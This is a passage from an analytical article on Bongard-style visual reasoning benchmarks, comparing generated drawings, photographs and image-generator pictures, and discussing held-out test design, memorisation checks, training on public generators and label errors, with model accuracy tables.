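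These results do not contradict the failures that Puebla and Bowers reported, because the conditions differ. Their networks trained on one kind of shape. The networks here trained on nine kinds other than the one tested and, if the test follows the same format as the exercises, were given a few labelled examples of the new kind before answering. Together, the three papers suggest that a same-different score depends on the training pictures, the training method and the test pictures. A network can have a general rule for sameness, but success on the shapes it trained on is poor evidence that it does.

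### How current models do

By late 2026, general-purpose models that read text and images could solve many generated puzzles without special training. In *AdaLoop*, Han, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on VisRO, a generator with 24 kinds of task, such as counting overlapping objects, following tangled lines and finding the fewest stops between stations on an invented metro map. Most tasks have answers that are hard to guess, such as a number or a list of positions.

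VisRO has two test sets, an ordinary one and a shifted one. The ordinary set has the same four levels of difficulty as the training data. The shifted problems are larger, or use rules or drawing styles that the training data leaves out. For example, the hardest ordinary problems about changes to a pile of blocks involve 8 to 10 added or removed blocks, and the shifted ones involve 12 to 16. The shifted metro maps use four drawing styles that the other maps don't. The table shows average accuracy over all 24 tasks, in percent. The models used their highest reasoning settings, with no tools and no time limit.

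| Model | Ordinary | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 30.1 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 28.3 | 14.0 |

For these models, the shifted set is only a harder test. Han and colleagues defined the shift relative to VisRO's training data, which the models had presumably not seen, so there is no reason to think the ordinary problems were more familiar to them than the shifted ones.

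The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On 3D block counting, Gemini 4 Argon fell from 65.0% to 8.3% and GPT-6 Astra only from 93.3% to 88.3%. On the logic matrix task, GPT-6 Astra fell from 96.7% to 20.0% while Gemini 4 Argon stayed at 98.3%. A harder set of pictures should lower both models' scores, so a large drop in only one suggests a weakness specific to that model, perhaps in how it reads the layout or formats its answer. Small differences on one task are weaker evidence, because each model answered 60 questions per task in each set, and at 80% accuracy chance typically moves such a score by about 5 points.

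Bongard-Forge100k, the set of rule problems from *RuleForge*, also separates familiar rules from new combinations of rules. GPT-6 Sol, which was not trained on either, picked the right rule from a list in 68.8% of problems with familiar rules and 84.1% of those with new combinations. When it had to explain the rule without a list, it was correct in 21.3% of problems with familiar rules and 5.3% of those with new combinations. The new combinations were therefore easier for this model in one format and harder in the other, so the names of test sets are not a reliable ranking of difficulty.

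### When models can train on the generator

Nie and colleagues published Bongard-LOGO's generator along with its problems, and Han and colleagues published VisRO's. This lets other researchers check the code, repair its flaws and make new test problems. It also lets anyone train a model on an unlimited supply of very similar problems.

*RuleForge* trained four small models, each on 86,000 Bongard-Forge100k problems along with exercises in writing programs that draw scenes. The table shows how often, in percent, each model picked the right rule from a list.

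| Model | Familiar rules, before | Familiar rules, after | New combinations, before | New combinations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 42.3 | 87.3 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 33.3 | 80.0 | 35.0 | 67.1 |
| UniLIP-3B | 64.1 | 85.0 | 37.6 | 66.0 |
| Show-o2-1.5B | 25.0 | 81.7 | 25.0 | 42.3 |

All four ended with scores above GPT-6 Sol's 68.8% on the familiar rules but well below its 84.1% on the new combinations. Someone who saw only the familiar-rule scores would conclude that these small models find visual rules better than one of OpenAI's leading models.

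Training raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 45 points on rules it had practised but lowered it by almost 4 points on new combinations of those rules. The new combinations weren't harder for the model to begin with, since it scored higher on them than on the familiar rules before training. The other three models improved on both sets, so what a model learns from generated problems can carry over to new combinations, but the amount varies a great deal between models. The scores are also less certain than one would expect from 3,500 test problems, because those problems come from only 24 combinations of rules and the researchers trained each model only once.

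Han and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small models on VisRO. After training on all 24 tasks, their best version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which processes each image several times guided by the question, scored 69.5% on the ordinary problems and 25.2% on the shifted ones. It kept about a third of its accuracy on the shifted problems, while GPT-6 Astra kept 87%.

A steep fall like this is not enough to show that a model has trained on the generator. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell just as steeply, from 30.1% to 11.0%, and Han and colleagues had not trained it on the generator. Weak models may lose more when problems get harder. Checking for an effect of training requires a score from before the training, which *RuleForge* provides.

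Training on one generator can also weaken a model's other abilities. When Han and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B three times as long on six VisRO tasks, its average score on those tasks rose from 45.1% to 49.9%. Its score on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, fell from 75.4% to 71.6%, and its score on reading text in photographs fell from 76.3% to 71.4%. The training data included 100,000 general examples meant to limit such forgetting.

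#### What a held-out set is held out from

The four Bongard-LOGO test sets were new to the 2020 networks because Nie and colleagues controlled everything those networks trained on. The sets may not be new to a model trained elsewhere. A developer who runs the public generator with its normal settings will produce problems about eight straight lines, and the held-out set will not be new to a model trained on those problems. This can also happen unintentionally, because copies of the problems or the code can end up in data collected from the web.

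Generating new problems with a different random seed can help show whether a model has memorised the published ones. If it has, it should score higher on the published problems than on new ones from the same generator. With 600 published and 600 new problems and an accuracy of about 80%, chance typically moves the difference between the two scores by about 2.3 points, so a gap of 10 points would be good evidence of memorisation. The new problems won't show whether a model has learned patterns specific to the generator, because they contain the same patterns.

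A held-out test set needs to differ from the training data in a way the model could not have practised. One option is to publish the generator but keep some of its settings private, such as a few attributes, drawing styles or combinations of rules, and use them only for testing. A private setting loses its value once it is published, or once a developer guesses it and trains on it, but the designer can replace it fairly easily. This is not possible with a fixed set such as Bongard's hundred printed problems.

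The designer can also train a model on the generator's output with the images removed, as Brown and colleagues did with questions like those in VSI-Bench, to see how much it improves from practice alone. This check suits question sets like VisRO's. A Bongard problem consists entirely of images, so the designer can instead train a model on measurements such as total line length or number of strokes, and see how much of the gain from training on the images it reproduces.

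## What generated images leave out

Before drawing their own images, Nie and colleagues tried to make Bongard problems from photographs in CelebA (celebrity portraits) and MS-COCO (everyday scenes). They gave up because they could not control what else the photographs showed, which left the concepts ambiguous. If the concept were "smiling" and all six positive portraits also happened to show long hair, a solver could not tell which rule the designer meant. A generator would vary the hair at random, but a designer working with photographs has to find other portraits, and can do so easily only for properties that someone has labelled.

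Drawings avoid this problem but raise doubts about what they test. Four reviewers described several of these doubts when Nie and colleagues submitted Bongard-LOGO to the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020.

### Objections to the drawings

Two reviewers of Bongard-LOGO worried about its thin black lines. Vision networks mostly learn from photographs, so a low score on line drawings might reflect unfamiliar input rather than weak reasoning. One reviewer suggested training a network on an ordinary recognition task with the same drawings. Nie and colleagues did this with "convex" and "have two parts", as described earlier, and the reviewer accepted the result. It shows that a network can learn to interpret these drawings with enough training, but it doesn't show that a model trained on photographs can already do so. The weak score of the CLIP-based method on Bongard-LOGO suggests that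 such a model may not be able to.

The other reviewer asked how a model would do if it received the problems as symbols, which for Bongard-LOGO could be the drawing commands. Johnson and colleagues mention a similar option for CLEVR, where a system could read the scene graph, giving it "perfect sight". In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), Wüst, Stammer and colleagues came close to such a test with rendered scenes like CLEVR's. They gave five open models ten scenes that obeyed a rule, such as "a small metal cube and a small metal sphere", and ten that broke it. The models then had to sort new scenes, and guessing would get 50% of them right.

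| How the system found the rule | Accuracy of the five models |
|---|---|
| The model looked at the scenes | 46 to 50% |
| The model read its own lists of the objects in each scene | 46 to 56% |
| A search program read the model's lists | 66 to 86% |

The lists contained much of what the models needed, so unfamiliar images cannot explain the whole failure. They may explain part of it, since the same models scored about 72 to 78% without help on photographs with logical rules about everyday objects. However, those rules were also different.

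The reviewer also objected that Bongard-LOGO requires a solver to treat a shape as the same at every angle, which is undesirable in ordinary object recognition. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a car on its roof is in a different situation from a car on its wheels. Convolutional networks are built to cope with shifts in position but not with rotation, and the reviewer thought that networks designed to ignore rotation might do much better. If so, part of the gap between networks and people would come from this missing feature rather than from trouble with concepts. Nie and colleagues did not address this in their reply. A designer could measure the effect by generating a version in which every shape keeps a fixed orientation and comparing the scores.

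Another reviewer argued that the format favours systems that infer programs, because a sequence of drawing commands produces every shape, and meta-learning, because the benchmark consists of many small learning exercises. The gains described earlier from training a network to write drawing commands support the first point. But programs also help with Bongard's own hand-drawn puzzles. Langenfeld and colleagues expected this because the geometric puzzles need a precision that programs have and verbal descriptions often lack.

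Nie and colleagues had warned that the benchmark might push research towards methods specialised for Bongard problems. A fourth reviewer found the warning odd, since a method that solves the problems would be worth combining with neural networks. The reviewer also asked how older hand-built methods would score. Nie and colleagues replied that the best existing rule-learning program relied on hand-written rules and had tackled only 39 selected problems, so they could not apply it to thousands of new ones. The 2020 scores therefore compare neural networks only with one another and with people.

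The reviewer who criticised the format also pointed out that Bongard-LOGO is in some ways narrower than Bongard's hundred puzzles. It has fewer kinds of shape and no filled areas, so it cannot include a rule such as "outlined or solid". Nie and colleagues answered that the generator could easily be extended to fill shapes, and that it already makes endless free-form shapes that Bongard's set lacks. Bongard-Forge100k has both outlined and filled objects, so the lack of filled shapes is a limit of Bongard-LOGO's generator, not of procedural generation in general.

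The same reviewer also makes a more basic complaint, which is harder to address by improving the generator. People bring years of rich visual experience to these puzzles, so it may be wrong to expect a system to learn the concepts from simple drawings alone.

### Same object, different action

Two years later, Nie and three other Bongard-LOGO authors returned to photographs as part of the team behind *Bongard-HOI* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022). Each of its concepts is a human-object interaction (HOI), such as riding a bicycle. The team had also considered concepts based on the colours and shapes of birds' parts and on facial features, but those labels were too noisy or required expert knowledge. Full scene descriptions did not work because each photograph fitted too many possible rules.

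The photographs come from HAKE, an existing collection with labels for 80 kinds of object and 117 actions. Jiang and colleagues control the object by using the same kind in every image in a problem. If the positives show people walking dogs, the negatives may show people washing or feeding them. The researchers also crop each photograph to a single interaction, which removes some of the surroundings.

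In photographs, background, clothing, lighting and posture remain uncontrolled. People tend to wash dogs near water and walk them outdoors, so a solver could sort many such pictures by their setting. The designer also cannot pair objects and actions as freely as Johnson and colleagues paired shapes and colours in CLEVR. HAKE's 80 objects and 117 actions could form 9,360 pairs, but the dataset has only 600, partly because many combinations do not occur.

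Using the same object in every picture also creates a shortcut. For the concept "carry surfboard", one system that Wüst and colleagues tested produced the rule "holding", which sorted nearly all the examples. Every picture contained a surfboard, so the rule did not need to include it. With 100 examples instead of 20, the system found a rule that included the surfboard.

The labels needed a lot of correction. A photograph of someone eating a carrot usually shows them holding it too, so it would be a poor negative example for "hold carrot". Jiang and colleagues kept only the more specific label in such cases. They merged actions that look alike, such as scratching and petting a cat, and split "hold banana" according to whether the person was about to eat it. Three crowd workers then tried every test problem, and the roughly 2.5% that none of them got right were discarded. People averaged 91.42%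 on the rest. Counting the discarded problems as failures would lower this to about 89%.

The best meta-learning method, Meta-Baseline, scored 55.82%, or 58.30% when given hand-drawn boxes around the people and objects. HOITrans, a network that detects who is doing what to which object, scored 62.46% even though its training covered all the actions and objects in the test. Its reasoning step was a fixed procedure that listed the interactions the network detected in the positive examples, removed any it also detected in the negative ones, and chose the most common one left.

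Jiang and colleagues take the low score as a sign that the benchmark requires more than recognition. But if the detections are right, the procedure should find the rule in most problems, so many of the errors probably began with the detections. If the detector wrongly finds the correct interaction in even one negative image, the procedure rejects the correct rule. Photographs therefore bring back the difficulty that the reviewers saw in line drawings.

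*Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reports that two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4V, beat HOITrans but scored well below people. Swapping the positive and negative labels did not significantly change GPT-4V's accuracy, which is some evidence that it had not memorised the published answers.

### Concepts that are hard to draw by program

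Bongard-HOI has 242 concepts, all of the form "person, action, object". *Bongard-OpenWorld* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) covers a much wider range, with 1,010 concepts, each used once. About three quarters come from phrases in captions of web images, and crowd workers wrote the rest, which were meant to require general knowledge. Some concepts are simple, such as "animals are running", but others, such as "a building in US capital" and "refraction of light on a glass cup", would be hard to write as a drawing program.

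For each concept, ChatGPT wrote ten descriptions that added irrelevant details and ten that kept only part of the concept. Annotators used some of these to search the web for positive and negative images. The descriptions control a few nuisances, but everything else in the pictures depends on what the search returns. To make the test images harder, Wu and colleagues used CLIP to compare the candidates with the examples. They chose the positive candidate least like the average positive example, and chose the negative one in a similar way.

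People scored 91.0%, the best trained network 64.0% and GPT-4V 54.0%. Two years later, Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025) found in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* that Qwen2.5-VL 72B, an open model, reached 93.6%. They used their own split of the data, so the comparison with people is approximate.

A much simpler method scored 86.8% on Bongard-OpenWorld without working out a rule. Like ProtoNet, it puts the test image in the group with the nearer average, but it works directly from the numbers the model's vision component produces for each image. Its margin over guessing was more than four fifths of the full model's. The method isn't necessarily using a shortcut, since pictures of running animals may be alike because they show running animals. Even so, a high score on Bongard-OpenWorld is weak evidence that a model compared the examples and worked out what they had in common.

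Some of the labels in this dataset are wrong. Wüst and colleagues found a staircase and a dining area among the positive examples of "wooden floor living room". In a problem about gift boxes with pink ribbons, the ribbons in both test images are white. A generator with a checker would have rejected these images. Wüst and colleagues looked for errors after their method failed to get the best score on the dataset, and they do not say how many problems are faulty. People's answers matched 91% of the labels, so errors in the test images probably affect only a minority of problems.

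Benchmark images hosted on the web are also disappearing. *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 14 images could be loaded from the published web addresses for only 44 of the 200 test problems. A few broken links are enough to cause this. If one image in ten is missing at random, a problem has only about a 23% chance (0.9¹⁴) of keeping all 14. GPT-4.1 scored 72.7% on the surviving problems, compared with 46.6% when it saw the test image without the twelve examples, so the test image alone did not give away the answer to this model. But with only 88 test images, chance typically moves such a score by about five points, and other groups may be able to load a different set of problems. A generator can recreate its images exactly from the code and the random seed.

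### Bongard's concepts in realistic pictures

Bongard-HOI and Bongard-OpenWorld replaced Bongard's abstract concepts with everyday ones. *Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) kept the abstract concepts but showed them with realistic objects. For example, one of Bongard's puzzles separates arrows that point in different directions from arrows that point the same way, and the new versions show the same contrast with realistic objects in place of the arrows.

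They started from Bongard-RWR, a set of 60 problems that people had assembled by hand from real images, and expanded it in these steps:

1. A vision-language model, Pixtral-12B, describes each image in words.
2. A language model writes 15 new descriptions that keep the concept but change the content.
3. An image generator, Flux.1-dev, turns each description into a picture.
4. Two people check whether the picture shows the intended concept and not the opposite one.
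5. A program picks sets of seven pictures per side that are as unlike one another as possible, six as examples and one for testing.

The last step controls for some irrelevant features of the pictures. If every picture for "vertical" were a tree, a solver could reasonably conclude that the rule was about trees. A mixture of trees, buildings and standing figures makes the intended rule clearer. Choosing among 16 possible concepts, the best model solved 50% of problems in the third with the least varied pictures and 62% in the third with the most varied.

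The designer still has less control over a picture's details than a drawing program would give, and has no scene graph to check. People rejected 30.2% of the images, and the two reviewers initially agreed on only 77.3% of them. Their review mattered, because the four models' accuracy fell by about 4 to 9 points when Pawlonka and colleagues built problems with one accepted and one rejected image on each side. The researchers dropped six of the 60 original problems because the image generator could not produce enough faithful pictures for them. The method therefore favours concepts that an image generator can already depict.

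Pawlonka and colleagues expanded the remaining 54 problems to 5,400 by making up to ten versions of each side and pairing them in every combination, but the number of concepts stayed at 49.

The tests used four open models that newer ones have since overtaken. The best, InternVL2.5 78B, picked the right concept 91% of the time from two options and 57% of the time from sixteen, where guessing gets about 6%. It did well with shape and size but fell below 50% on angles and rotation. When the models had to sort a new image onto the correct side, they scored 48 to 50%, no better than chance. Choosing a concept may be easier because the wrong options come from other problems, so a model can rule out many of them from a general impression. A simple method based on overall image similarity scored 52% on the sorting task. This is not the method that reached 86.8% on Bongard-OpenWorld, but the contrast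 suggests that overall similarity helps much less when the concept is abstract.

Pawlonka and colleagues argue that generated pictures work as well as real ones, because the models' scores on the two correlate at above 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each correlation uses only four points, one for each number of options, and accuracy falls on both kinds of picture as options are added. Their comparison by concept is more informative. Scores differed by at most 10 points for 40 of the 54 concepts, but for seven concepts they were more than 20 points higher on the generated pictures. Removing the colour from the pictures left scores about the same or raised them, so the models were probably not relying on colour.

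### Which images for which purpose

Drawn or rendered images are the best choice for finding out what a system relies on, because only they let a designer set a nuisance variable exactly, change it alone and retest. They also suit training, for which Bongard-OpenWorld supplies only 610 problems. But Johnson and colleagues warn that accuracy on CLEVR is "not an end goal in itself" and recommend using CLEVR together with other datasets. A program written specifically for CLEVR's few shapes and colours might do well there but would fail on real scenes.

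Photographs are better than generated images for testing whether a system can use a concept in the world, especially one that depends on general knowledge. Their labels need careful checking, and designers should distribute the images themselves where licences allow, because web links stop working. A similarity test like the one Vompa and colleagues used is also worth running, since it shows how much of the score a system can get without finding the rule.

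Pictures from an image generator are most useful for testing whether a model still recognizes an abstract concept when its appearance changes. They are more informative when the model is also tested on drawings of the same concepts. If a model solves Bongard's arrow puzzle as a drawing but fails on the realistic versions, it may have learned something specific to line drawings, or it may have trouble finding the relevant feature in a cluttered scene. If it fails only on the drawing, a likely explanation is that it is unfamiliar with line drawings, the possibility the Bongard-LOGO reviewers raised.
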